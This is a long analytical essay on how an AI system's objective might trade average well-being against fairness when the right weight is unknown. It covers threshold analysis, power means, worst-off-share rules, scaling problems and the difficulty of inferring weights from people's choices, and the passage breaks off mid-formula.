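# Weighting Benefit Against Fairness in an AI System's Objective When the Right Weight Is Unknown

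## What is being weighed, and why the weight matters

An AI system's objective is the quantity that its designers build or train it to maximize. When the system's decisions affect many people, the objective can have two parts. A benefit term measures the well-being that those decisions produce, in total or on average. A fairness term measures how evenly people share in that well-being, or in access to it. Many changes improve both, but when a change improves one and worsens the other, the designers have to decide how much average well-being is worth giving up to reduce unfairness by one unit. A written objective expresses that decision as a number called the weight, usually written λ (lambda), but nobody knows its right value.

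*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* notes that organisations already use AI to allocate medical resources, make hiring and admissions decisions, process loan applications and distribute social benefits. In *The Political Economy of AI*, the economist Kasy (2024) describes such systems as maximising a single measurable objective in a world where people want different things, so that nearly every decision rule produces winners and losers. Comparing two rules requires a social welfare function, which turns the well-being levels of everyone affected into one score.

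Leaving the fairness term out still chooses a weight, because it is the same as setting λ to zero. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue similarly in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that training an ordinary prediction model for the highest average accuracy already takes a view on how value should be shared, because it counts every person's correct prediction equally. In their example, a school has money to help some students through an exit exam. It trains a model to predict which students the help will work for and admits those students. This maximises the number of successes but ignores who succeeds and how much passing would have meant to each student.

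### What the two terms measure

Much of the technical literature uses "benefit" to mean something other than the well-being of the people affected. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) sets fairness between groups against the decision-maker's utility, which for a lender could simply be profit. The weight would then express how much profit a gain in fairness is worth, so it can't be carried over to a system whose benefit term is the average well-being of the applicants.

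Fairness terms vary even more. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes equitability (everyone ends up equally well off), envy-freeness (nobody would rather have someone else's share) and maximin (the worst-off person does as well as possible). Other definitions, common in work on hiring and lending, compare how accurately the system sorts people by merit in each group. Kasy objects that a system can satisfy these while people's lives stay very unequal. A lender who foresaw every default and lent only to people who would repay would pass several of the standard tests, however the loans affected the distribution of well-being. Kasy would rather measure the consequences for welfare directly, as the example below does.

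### Three policies and two thresholds

Suppose an AI system must choose one of three policies for two groups of equal size. Policy A raises the well-being of the first group by 10 and of the second by 2. B gives them 7 and 4, and C gives 5 to each. A simple way to combine benefit and fairness is to take the mean gain and subtract λ times the gap between the groups:

W = mean − λ × gap

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Mean | Gap | Score W |
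|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 − 8λ |
| B | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | 3 | 5.5 − 3λ |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

At λ = 0 only the mean counts, and A wins with 6. As λ rises, A's score falls fastest because its gap is the widest. A and B tie where 6 − 8λ = 5.5 − 3λ, which is at λ = 0.1. B and C tie where 5.5 − 3λ = 5, at λ = 1/6, or about 0.167. So A wins below 0.1, B wins between 0.1 and about 0.167, and C wins above that. (A and C tie at 0.125, but B beats both of them there, with 5.125 against 5, so that crossing decides nothing.)

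Each threshold is the amount of mean well-being lost per unit of gap closed. Moving from A to B lowers mean well-being by 0.5 and closes the gap by 5, or 0.1 per unit. Moving from B to C lowers it by another 0.5 but closes the gap by only 3, or about 0.167 per unit. Someone whose λ is 0.12 should therefore move from A to B but not on to C.

This means that the weight matters only where it crosses a threshold. Two people who set λ at 0.11 and 0.16 want the same policy, while two who set it at 0.09 and 0.11 want different ones, even though their weights are closer. The choice of policy makes a large difference to the policy's second group, who get 2 under A and 4 under B. Health economists already reason this way. *Methods to promote equity in health resource allocation* recommends threshold analysis, which shows the critical values of the fairness parameter across a range of value judgements,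 alongside experiments that try to measure the parameter.

λ is easy to confuse with a welfare weight, which is how much one person's or group's gain counts relative to another's. In this example the two convert. As long as the first group is at least as well off as the second, W equals (0.5 − λ) times the first group's gain plus (0.5 + λ) times the second's. At λ = 0.1, then, a unit of well-being for the second group counts 1.5 times as much as a unit for the first, and at λ = 1/6 it counts twice as much. Many people will find it easier to have an opinion about those ratios than about λ. The conversion depends on the formula, and there are other formulas: *When to Ask a Question* (2026), for instance, uses a single parameter that runs from the plain sum of utilities to a concern for the worst-off alone.

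### Ruling options out without knowing λ

A fourth policy that gives the groups 6 and 3 would have a mean of 4.5 and a gap of 3. B has the same gap and a higher mean, so no value of λ could make the fourth policy the best choice, and people who disagree completely about fairness can agree to drop it. A, B and C form the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no other option is better on one term without being worse on the other.

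Dropping the dominated options can settle much of a decision without a choice of weight. *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, a tutorial for health economists, works through a choice between screening strategies. A dominance test eliminates two of them, and only the ranking of the remaining two requires a value for inequality aversion, the parameter that sets how strongly a social welfare function favours the worse off.

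Researchers often trace the frontier by solving the problem repeatedly with different weights. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) does this with a weight between 0 and 1, to show the people involved how much performance they would give up for each level of fairness. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) proves that, for the classifiers it studies, this method can find the whole frontier, because every point on it is optimal for some λ. The method can miss points when there are only a few policies to choose from. If B gave the groups 6.6 and 3.6, its mean would be 5.1 and its gap 3. It would still be on the frontier, but at every λ either A or C would outscore it.

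Someone still has to choose a trade-off between benefit and fairness. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) plots a bank's utility against the utility of the worse-off group among men and women who repay their loans. It identifies a few points that stakeholders might find reasonable, but says the framework offers "no principled solution" for choosing a valid trade-off value. *FairPOT* (2025), a method for adjusting risk scores, likewise leaves the final λ to the decision-maker's preference and the context of deployment. In such cases λ is a tuning parameter that designers adjust until the system's behaviour is acceptable, not a value they derive from theory.

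We can work out λ from people's choices only if the data identify it, meaning that ideal, unlimited data of the given kind would fix its value. Someone who picks B from the three policies a million times has shown at most that their λ lies between 0.1 and about 0.167. Richer choices narrow the range, but only with further assumptions.

### Where the weights are

In the United States, a published formula ranks patients waiting for donor lungs. The *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score*, which the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) updated in May 2026, lists eight attributes. Each candidate gets a rating between 0 and 100 per cent on each attribute, and the score is the weighted sum of these ratings. Expected survival without a transplant and expected survival after one each have a weight of 23.6111. Being under 18 at registration has a weight of 18.8889,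 and placement efficiency, which gives more points to candidates whose hospital is closer to the donor, has a weight of 15. The formula is hardly AI, though two of its main inputs are statistical predictions. It has several weights where the example has one, but each plays the same role as λ.

Because the weights are public, both sides of a dispute can see exactly which number they disagree about. In November 2025 the board of the national transplant network voted to raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10 to 15 and to shrink all the others in proportion. It hoped to reduce the number of lungs that go to patients outside the official order. In a public comment on HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha objected that the change "trades away equity to solve an operational problem". Two directors of the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital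 feared for older patients who depend on lungs from further away. Respiratory Therapy, a trade outlet, reported a study from Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University that supports such worries. In the study, hard-to-match patients, such as those with blood type O, lost more priority under policies that emphasise distance.

Language models rarely offer anything so definite. One exception in research is *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026), where designers set explicit numerical tolerances for unfairness and can vary them to move along the frontier. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has no such setting. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes its steps. An annotator sees a prompt with two candidate responses and marks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model that gives each response a single score, so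 that a larger gap between two scores means a higher probability that annotators prefer the higher-scoring response. Finally, they tune the language model to produce responses with high scores.

Nobody writes down a λ in this process. But annotators disagree, and any way of pooling their answers favours some of them over others. One theoretical motivation for the method is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) explains that, under Harsanyi's conditions, the only acceptable social welfare function is the sum of individual utilities. Such a reward would have no separate fairness term, so its λ would be zero. The training may do something else in practice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that the standard fit combines differing annotators' answers like a Borda count, a voting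 rule that scores each option by its average rank.

The three policies show how far apart those can be. Suppose annotators from the two groups compare the policies, and each prefers whatever gives their own group more. The first group ranks them A, B, C and the second ranks them C, B, A. With equal numbers from each group, the Borda count is a three-way tie. If 60 per cent come from the first group, A wins, and if 60 per cent come from the second, C wins. B never wins outright. An outsider who saw only the result would infer a λ below 0.1 in one case and above 0.167 in the other, although only the developers' choice of annotators had changed. Real annotators are less selfish and less consistent than this. Still, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly concludes that a policy trained on pooled ratings from an unrepresentative group of contractors optimises an implicit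 aggregation rule, not society's preferences. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), the damage to welfare occurs where the training data systematically misrepresent people on matters that are also socially important once the model is in use.

Developers' written guidance does not give a value for λ either. *Desired behaviors* traces how "helpful, honest, and harmless" became the usual criteria for annotators. The researchers who proposed these criteria said they chose them partly because they are "simple and memorable". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, generally favours good judgement over strict rules and names considerations for the model to weigh together. That may well be wise for a system that meets situations nobody foresaw, but it leaves no λ to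 inspect.

### The weight people hold and the weight a system should have

The right weight can be unknown in two ways. One is that we may not know how much average well-being people would in fact give up for a fairer distribution. *Are healthful behavior change policies ever unethical?* uses inequality aversion as a measure of what a society is willing to trade. Researchers can try to estimate this, and *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* (2026) cites a survey that put the English public's inequality aversion for health at around 10, on a scale where 0 means that only the total counts. Such figures assume that respondents have a settled view to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions this assumption for people who rate AI responses, and argues that their answers range from stable preferences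 to responses with no preference behind them.

The other kind of ignorance is moral, and better surveys don't remove it. Suppose a flawless survey found that everyone held a λ of 0.08. A system that followed it would choose A, and half the population would gain 2 instead of the 5 they would have gained under C. Someone could accept the survey's findings and still call that unjust. Past decisions are no safer as a guide. Kasy points out that one can work backwards from the policies a society has adopted to the welfare weights that would justify them, and suggests reading those weights as a measure of effective social power, which is very different from a measure of justice.

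There is a reasonable case for basing a system's weight on the weights people hold. Kasy argues that control over AI objectives should be democratic, and specifically that it should lie with the people the decisions affect. It is hard to name anyone with a better claim. But this is also a moral position, and it needs a rule for combining the weights of people who disagree. If half the public holds a λ of 0.05 and the other half holds 0.25, the first half wants A and the second wants C. A system that used the average, 0.15, would choose B, which is everyone's second choice.

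## Choosing the form and units of the objective

The thresholds of 0.1 and 0.167 apply only to the formula mean − λ × gap. A designer who switches to another formula, with different parameters, can end up with a different policy without changing any moral view. Units matter too, because we can't interpret a λ of 0.12 without knowing what it multiplies.

### Subtracting a penalty for inequality

A designer could subtract a measure of inequality other than the gap from the mean. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Welfare-based Fairness through Optimization*, list several. The best known is the Gini coefficient, which is the average difference between pairs of people divided by twice the mean. It is 0.33 for policy A, 0.14 for B and 0 for C. Chen and Hooker consider such measures unsuitable on their own for deciding who gets a mortgage, because the measures don't account for overall well-being. Combining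 one with a measure of benefit solves this problem, and they cite a food-bank model that combines the Gini coefficient with the amount of food agencies receive.

This form suits a decision that affects a few named groups, because λ is the rate of exchange and anyone can check the arithmetic. But a standard formula can set λ without showing it. One common version multiplies the mean by (1 − Gini) and has no explicit parameter. For two groups of equal size, this is the same as subtracting 0.25 times the gap from the mean, so a designer who adopts it as a neutral default has set λ to 0.25 and chosen C.

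The formula allows λ to be set too high. The first group's gain is multiplied by (0.5 − λ), which is negative when λ is above 0.5. At λ = 0.6, cutting the first group's gain under A from 10 to 5, with no benefit to anyone, raises the score from 1.2 to 1.7. Few people want a system to do that, so in the two-group example λ should be at most 0.5, where only the worse-off group's gain counts.

With the gap in the objective, the ranking of two options can also depend on a group that gets the same benefit under both. Suppose a third group gets 20 under either option. At λ = 0.1, giving the other two groups 10 and 2 scores 8.87, and giving them 5 each scores 8.5. If the third group gets 5 instead, the order reverses, because the first option scores 4.87 and the second scores 5. Someone who thinks fairness is about how people stand relative to everyone else may welcome this, but someone who thinks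 the third group is irrelevant because the choice doesn't affect it needs a different formula.

### The power mean

The power mean builds concern for the worse off into the average itself. It raises each person's well-being u to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root:

M_p = ((u₁^p + u₂^p + … + uₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 the power mean is the ordinary mean. As p falls, low values pull the result down more. It becomes the geometric mean at p = 0 (as a limit) and the harmonic mean at p = −1, and as p goes to −∞ only the minimum counts. The inequality aversion parameter is ε = 1 − p. If one person is twice as well off as another, a small gain to the worse-off person counts 2^ε times as much as the same gain to the better-off person. That is equal weight at ε = 0, twice the weight at ε = 1, and four times the weight at ε = 2.

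| p | ε | A (10, 2) | B (7, 4) | C (5, 5) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.24 | 5.40 | 5 | B |
| 0 | 1 | 4.47 | 5.29 | 5 | B |
| −1 | 2 | 3.33 | 5.09 | 5 | B |
| −2 | 3 | 2.77 | 4.91 | 5 | C |
| −∞ | ∞ | 2 | 4 | 5 | C |

A scores highest when p is above about 0.62, B when p is between about −1.49 and 0.62, and C when p is lower. Each score is the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the policy. At p = 0, for example, A is as good as everyone having 4.47, so someone who chose that p would give up as much as 1.53 of A's mean of 6 to eliminate the gap.

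There is an argument that this is the only reasonable family. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, starts from five standard conditions:

- Raising someone's well-being and lowering nobody's raises the score.
- It doesn't matter who is who.
- The ranking of options has no sudden jumps.
- People who fare the same under both options don't affect the comparison.
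- Multiplying everyone's well-being by the same number never reverses a comparison.

Only power means, and functions that rank options in the same order as a power mean, satisfy all five. Cousins then adds two conditions that fix the units: doubling everyone's well-being doubles the score, and a population in which everyone has a well-being of 1 scores 1. Only power means themselves satisfy these as well. If we also require that distributing a fixed total more evenly never lowers the score, p must be 1 or less. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) restates the result with a weight for each group, which can represent the group's size.

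The argument depends on its conditions, and the fourth is the most open to question. It rules out the gap formula because of how that formula behaves with a third group, as described above. People who think fairness is relational will reject this condition and keep the formula.

Many engineers use a version called alpha fairness, which sums u^(1−α)/(1−α) over everyone and ranks options exactly as the power mean does when α = ε. Chen and Hooker note that the case α = 1 is common in telecommunications. The power mean is the better choice for anything the public or an auditor will see, because alpha fairness scores are hard to read. At ε = 2, alpha fairness gives A, B and C scores of −0.6, −0.393 and −0.4, in units of one over well-being, while the power mean gives 3.33, 5.09 and 5.

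The power mean suits decisions that affect many people at very different levels, with no obvious groups to compare. But hardly anyone has a view about p. Chen and Hooker admit that any particular value is difficult to justify to the people affected, and Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, warn that the best policy can be highly sensitive to p. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) tries to learn p from data about a decision-maker's judgments instead.

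### The worst-off share

Fan, Qi and Xu (2026), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, propose a parameter that is much easier to explain. Line everyone up from worst off to best off, take the bottom share α, and maximise that share's average well-being:

W_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(t) dt

Here F⁻¹(t) is the well-being of the person at position t in the line. (This α is a share of the population and is unrelated to the α in alpha fairness.) At α = 1 the formula gives the mean, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the minimum. No subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the population can have an average below this score.

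With two equal groups and α of at least 0.5, the formula is again mean − λ × gap, with λ = 1/(2α) − 1/2. A scores highest when α is above 0.83, B when it is between 0.75 and 0.83, and C when it is below 0.75. With more than two groups, the two formulas are no longer equivalent.

Fan and colleagues tried the method on data from the National Job Training Partnership Act Study, an American experiment on job training. Policies that targeted the bottom 25 or 30 per cent of outcomes also did well on a range of other objectives, whereas policies that targeted the bottom 80 per cent, or the mean, could leave the bottom 25 per cent substantially worse off. This supports choosing a small α when the right value is unknown, though the evidence comes from one dataset.

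The formula gives equal weight to everyone in the worst-off share. With α = 0.25, moving well-being from someone at the 20th percentile to someone at the 5th leaves the score unchanged, whereas the power mean (for p below 1) would increase. The worst-off share therefore works best for a programme with a target population, such as the bottom quarter, and works badly when the differences within that population are the problem.

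### Rules that switch between the total and the worst off

Some people don't trade benefit against fairness at a steady rate. They put the worst off first until it costs too much and then go for the total. Chen and Hooker describe a rule of this kind by Hooker and Williams, with a parameter Δ (delta):

W_Δ = (n − 1)Δ + Σ max(uᵢ − Δ, u_min)

Anyone within Δ of the worst-off person counts at that person's level, u_min, and anyone further ahead counts at their own level minus Δ. With two groups, and a constant Δ added, the score is the total if the gap is wider than Δ and twice the lower level plus Δ if it is narrower. The score depends only on the total when Δ = 0, and only on the worst off when Δ is large enough.

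In the example, A scores 12 for any Δ up to 8 and C scores 10 + Δ, so C overtakes A at Δ = 2. B, the compromise, never wins because the rule switches between the two extremes, which may be a reason to use it or to avoid it. Chen and Hooker like the rule for mortgages because loan officers can say who counts as disadvantaged more easily than they can choose a value for ε. They also point out that the score doesn't rise when disadvantaged people other than the very worst off become better off, as long as those people stay within Δ of the bottom. Their own version fixes this flaw by considering the worst off, then the second worst off, and so on.

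The opposite rule maximises the total until inequality becomes too great, then prioritises the worst off. If the limit were a gap of 4, the simplest version of this rule would choose B, the policy with the highest total within that limit. The rule closely resembles setting a hard constraint on unfairness instead of a weight.

| Formula | Chooses A | Chooses B | Chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean − λ × gap | λ below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.167 | above 0.167 |
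| Power mean, in p | p above 0.62 | −1.49 to 0.62 | below −1.49 |
| Power mean, in ε | ε below 0.38 | 0.38 to 2.49 | above 2.49 |
| Worst-off share | α above 0.83 | 0.75 to 0.83 | below 0.75 |
| Hooker–Williams rule | Δ below 2 | never | above 2 |

No fixed multiplier converts λ into ε. From the first threshold to the second, λ rises by two-thirds, while ε rises more than sixfold. When the gap between two equal-sized groups is modest, their power mean is roughly the mean minus ε × gap² / (8 × mean). Because the penalty grows with the square of the gap, a small ε is enough to rule out A, whose gap is 8, but ruling out B, whose gap is 3, takes a much larger ε. The safest way to translate someone's λ into an ε is to check which of the actual options ranks highest under each value.

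### Units, zero points and effective weights

Suppose a designer divides the gap by 8, so that it runs from 0 for C to 1 for A. The thresholds move from 0.1 and 0.167 to 0.8 and 1.33. A λ of 0.12, which used to select B, now selects A, even though nobody's values have changed. If the penalty is instead on the Gini coefficient, the thresholds are about 2.54 and 3.67. Readers can't interpret a published λ without its units, which in the original example are units of average well-being per unit of gap.

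The power mean doesn't have this problem, because multiplying everyone's well-being by ten doesn't change the ranking, but it is sensitive to where zero lies. The example uses gains. Suppose we use levels instead, and both groups start at 50, so that A leaves them at 60 and 52, B at 57 and 54, and C at 55 each. The λ thresholds stay the same, since adding 50 to everyone changes neither the gap nor the differences between the means. But the ε thresholds rise from 0.38 and 2.49 to about 4.1 and 26.6. With the survey estimate mentioned earlier, which put the English public's inequality aversion for health at around 10, we would choose C using gains and B using levels.

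When p is 0 or below, a power mean of gains gives a score of zero to any policy under which one group gains nothing, however much the others gain. If anyone loses, the power mean is generally undefined. A designer whose system might harm someone should therefore apply it to levels rather than gains.

Machine learning developers usually minimise errors instead of maximising benefits. Cousins shows that the two are not equivalent once the objective includes fairness, so choosing whether to count errors or successes is partly a fairness decision. For example, one classifier might be wrong 10 per cent of the time for one group and 2 per cent for another, while a second is wrong 6.5 per cent of the time for both. The equal classifier has the better (lower) power mean of errors at p = 2, at 6.5 against 7.2. If we count correct answers instead, the unequal classifier's rates are 90 and 98 per cent,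 which are nearly equal in proportion. It then scores higher than the equal classifier even at ε = 2, by 93.8 to 93.5.

Equal weights have a similar problem. If a designer gives the mean and the gap a weight of 1 each, the gap still has eight times the influence, because it varies by 8 across the three policies while the mean varies by 1. As a result, C wins easily. A term's influence depends on its effective weight, which is its nominal weight multiplied by how much the term varies across the options. The published lung score works the same way. If two candidates differ by 10 percentage points on expected survival after a transplant, the score moves by about 2.4 points. If they differ by 50 points on placement efficiency, it moves by 7.5, even though placement efficiency has a smaller nominal weight.

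The usual remedy is to rescale each term to run from 0 to 1 over the available options. With equal weights, B then wins, because the effective λ is 1/8. But if we add a useless policy that gives each group 1, the mean ranges from 1 to 6 instead of 5 to 6, the effective λ becomes 5/8, and C wins, even though nobody would choose the added policy. It is better to set the endpoints in advance, from the best and worst results that could plausibly occur, and keep them when the list of options changes.

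A worked example in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (Kinney, 2025) shows how easily scale can mislead. It evaluates COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. An audit by Angwin and colleagues had made COMPAS notorious for unfairness to Black defendants. On the error rate that Kinney compares, they fare much worse, at nearly 44 per cent against 29 per cent for everyone else. Kinney scores COMPAS on two measures of accuracy and one of fairness, and turns each score into a utility by taking the reciprocal of its distance from perfection. The utility is 6.90 for fairness and 2.18 and 1.35 for the accuracy measures, so someone who cares only about fairness would rate COMPAS more highly than anyone who gives accuracy any weight.

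Kinney suggests either accepting that COMPAS is even more inaccurate than it is unfair or changing the fairness utility. Taking the logarithm of that utility lowers it to 1.93, below the better accuracy score. I think we learn little about COMPAS from either option, because a gap in error rates and an accuracy score have no common unit until someone chooses one.

### Counting unfairness twice

A benefit term usually assumes that each person's well-being depends only on what that person gets. Chen and Hooker make this assumption explicitly and call it typical. It fails if the designer measures well-being by asking people how they are doing, because people who resent an unfair system may report lower well-being. The unfairness then lowers the objective twice, once through the benefit term and once through the fairness term.

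Suppose resentment lowers everyone's reported well-being by 0.05 for each unit of gap. The reported mean is then the true mean minus 0.05 × gap, and the gap is unchanged. A designer who sets λ at 0.08 expects the system to pick A, but it behaves as if λ were 0.13. A then scores 4.96, B 5.11, and C 5, so the system picks B. If only the worse-off group feels resentment, the reported gap also widens, which inflates both penalties.

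This isn't always a mistake. Someone can hold that unfairness is bad partly in itself and partly because the resentment it causes is a harm. That person should count both, but set λ to cover only the first. The mistake is to choose λ to cover both and then apply it to well-being data that already include some of the resentment. Designers can avoid this by measuring well-being through things such as health or income, which leave out feelings about other people's shares, or by choosing λ with the same well-being measure that the system will use.

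Another version of this error can occur when the outcome is money. An extra dollar usually improves a poor person's well-being more than a rich person's, so converting income into well-being already favours the poor. If a designer then applies an ε estimated for income to well-being, the designer counts that advantage twice. Fan and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the outcome itself as welfare, but this assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone and makes α the only source of extra weight for the worse off.

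### Whether one number can do the job

All these formulas work only if benefit and fairness can go on one scale. Kinney argues that they should, and that the overall value of a prediction algorithm must be a weighted sum of utilities, one for each measure of accuracy or fairness that we care about. He adapts Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, replacing people with measures. The argument has three premises. The first is that, for each measure, we can rank uncertain prospects by their expected utility. The second is that we can rank prospects overall in the same way. The third is that two prospects that are equally good on every measure are equally good overall. The weighted sum follows mathematically from these premises. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which Kinney leaves to deliberation.

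The third premise is the controversial one. Suppose one system has an equal chance of turning out like A (mean 6, gap 8) or like C (mean 5, gap 0), and another has an equal chance of a mean of 6 with no gap or a mean of 5 with a gap of 8. Both offer the same chances of each mean and of each gap, so the premise requires us to be indifferent between them. But someone who thinks a wide gap is worse when the mean is also low will prefer the first system, and that view seems perfectly sensible.

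Kinney replies that the theorem still holds if we add a utility that responds to combinations of measures. This is true, but the objective then has an extra term with its own weight, so a single λ no longer describes it. And if we allow any combination, we could enter our overall judgment as one of the utilities, which would make the theorem uninformative.

Kinney also considers an objection from the economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, who hold that what matters is how things actually turn out. Two prospects can look equally good in advance even though only one risks a terrible result for somebody. Kinney concedes that the objection is strong when the utilities are the well-being of actual people, since one person's gain doesn't make up for another's loss. He denies that it applies to measures, because nobody is wronged when an accuracy score comes out low. This reply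 is good for the prediction algorithms he discusses, but weaker for an objective like the one in the example, where the mean and the gap both summarise what happens to real people.

A designer can also replace the third premise with the premise that a prospect is better overall if it is better on every measure. Kinney acknowledges John Weymark's result that the weighted sum then no longer follows. Kinney thinks the drawbacks of giving up the original premise are too great, but a designer who prefers the power mean has some reason to accept them.

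The philosopher Ruth Chang rejects a more basic assumption, that a complete overall ranking exists. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, explains her argument with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet. Neither tastes better to you. If they tasted equally good, adding whipped cream to the pie would make it better than the sorbet, since you like pie better with cream. But you may still not prefer the pie with cream to the sorbet. If so, neither of the original desserts is better, and they aren't equally good either. Chang calls them "on a par", meaning that we can compare them, but not by placing them on a common scale.

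One could object that you are simply unsure which dessert you prefer. Chang answers that you know how both taste to you, so you have nothing left to be unsure about. This answer is persuasive for desserts but less so for policies, because nobody has the same authority over what is fair as over their own tastes, and much of our hesitation between A and C could be ordinary moral uncertainty.

Goodman extends the argument to AI. Machine learning needs an objective that reduces everything to a single number, so it can't represent options that are on a par. He thinks rival definitions of fairness are such options, and cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that three plausible fairness conditions are in general incompatible. But one of the three could still be the best, so parity needs a separate argument.

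Suppose Chang is right all the same, and someone finds A and C on a par even after both groups' gains under C rise from 5 to 5.1. No single λ can describe this judgment, because A and C tie only at λ = 0.125, where any improvement to C would make C better. A range of λ can describe it. Suppose this person calls one policy better than another only if it scores higher at every λ from 0.11 to 0.15. A scores 5.12 at 0.11 and 4.8 at 0.15, so it is neither better nor worse than C, whether C scores 5 or 5.1.

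A system that has to act still needs a way to choose within the range. On Chang's view, people resolve hard choices by committing to an option, and the commitment gives them a reason they didn't have before. Goodman insists that only people can do this, but accepts that an AI system can then apply the conception of fairness they have committed to. In practice this is close to Kinney's position that people should settle the weights by deliberation. The two positions differ on whether there was a right weight to find beforehand. If there wasn't, someone who can't decide between 0.11 and 0.15 may be reporting their values accurately, and a more precise survey wouldn't narrow the range.

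## Why choices and past decisions do not reveal a single weight

A designer who has fixed the formula and its units can try to estimate λ from people's decisions, inferring a high λ when someone keeps giving up average well-being to close gaps. This inference can fail in at least five ways. Fixing each one requires a different kind of data or an extra assumption, because more decisions of the same kind don't help.

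### One choice only gives a range

Picking B from the three policies shows only that a person's λ is between 0.1 and 0.167. A second choice, between B and a policy that gives both groups 5.1, narrows this range. The two policies tie where 5.5 − 3λ = 5.1, which is at λ = 0.133. If the person keeps B, their λ is between 0.1 and 0.133, and if they switch, it is between 0.133 and 0.167. Each well-chosen question halves the range, so after five of them it is about 0.002 wide.

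Past decisions are harder to use because nobody designed them to be informative, and we also have to know which options the decision-maker had. If C was never available, an official who chose B over A has shown only that their λ is above 0.1. It could be 0.3, but an analyst who wrongly assumed that C was available would put it below 0.167. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and colleagues in which such mistakes were sometimes catastrophic for the inference.

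The same problem affects the power mean. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* considers an analyst who knows every person's utility under each option and sees which option a decision-maker preferred. In its simplest example, one option gives two people utilities of 3 and 0, and the other gives them 1 each. Someone who chooses the equal option has a p below about 0.63, a range that runs from mild concern for the worse off to concern only for the person with the least.

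The paper also proves that an analyst needs few comparisons. The number grows only with the logarithm of the population if the analyst knows how much each person counts, and slightly faster than the population otherwise. But these guarantees only limit how often the learned function predicts the wrong choice, and it can predict well with a p that is far from the truth. For example, p = 0.6 and p = −1.4 both predict the choice of B from the three policies. When one person is half as well off as another, a small gain to the worse-off person counts 1.3 times as much as the same gain to the other person under p = 0.6, and 5.3 times as much under p = −1.4.

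This doesn't always matter. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that every objective that fits the data may lead to the same outcome. In this case they all do, until someone proposes a policy that gives everyone 5.1.

### Different motives can fit the same choices

For two people, the gap is twice the difference between the mean and the minimum. Substituting this into the formula gives

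mean − λ × gap = (1 − 2λ) × mean + 2λ × minimum

At λ = 0.12, for example, B scores 5.14 on both sides, as 5.5 − 0.36 on the left and 0.76 × 5.5 + 0.24 × 4 on the right. The left side describes someone who dislikes gaps, while the right side describes someone who doesn't mind gaps but cares about the worst-off person as well as the average. They will agree about every choice that affects two people or two groups of equal size, so we can't tell them apart from such choices, however many we observe.

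Concern for the worst off and dislike of gaps can lead to different choices when there is a third person. For example, (2, 5, 8) and (2, 3, 10) both have a mean of 5 and a minimum of 2, so someone who cares only about the average and the worst off is indifferent between them. Someone who dislikes gaps prefers the first, because the difference between its highest and lowest values is 6 rather than 8. A designer who estimated λ from choices about two groups and then built a system for ten would have to guess which motive to apply.

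A preference for (2, 5, 8) still has more than one explanation. It could reflect a dislike of gaps, or it could reflect a power mean, under which the two units count for more when they go to the middle person than to the person at the top. At p = 0, for example, (2, 5, 8) scores 4.31 and the other option scores 3.91. We can separate the two explanations by changing the well-being of someone whom the choice doesn't affect. As the earlier example with a third group showed, this can reverse the ranking for someone who dislikes gaps, but never under a power mean. This is a good reason for experiments to involve three or more people.

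Decisions about who gets help do not reveal a single weight either. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) show that a programme that puts poor people first is consistent with giving their welfare a higher, equal or lower weight than other people's. Suppose a clinic has one place and gives it to a poor patient instead of a rich one. If both would benefit equally, the clinic must give the poor patient's benefit at least as much weight as the rich patient's. If the poor patient would benefit twice as much, the clinic could give each unit of that patient's benefit half the weight and still make the same decision.

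Estimates of how much each patient gains help with this, but the clinic may have expected different gains when it made its decisions. It may also have acted on something that the analyst left out. Björkegren and colleagues warn that if a policy is racially biased and the analyst's model omits race, the bias can show up as a preference for some income level. To estimate everything together, they also need a characteristic that affects how much people benefit but not the weight the policy gives them.

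### When the data record only income

Governments record incomes far more often than well-being. A second parameter, γ (gamma), describes how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. At γ = 0 a dollar is worth the same to everyone. For γ below 1 we can write a person's well-being as income y raised to the power 1 − γ. A power mean then raises well-being to the power 1 − ε, so income enters as

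(y^(1−γ))^(1−ε) = y^((1−γ)(1−ε))

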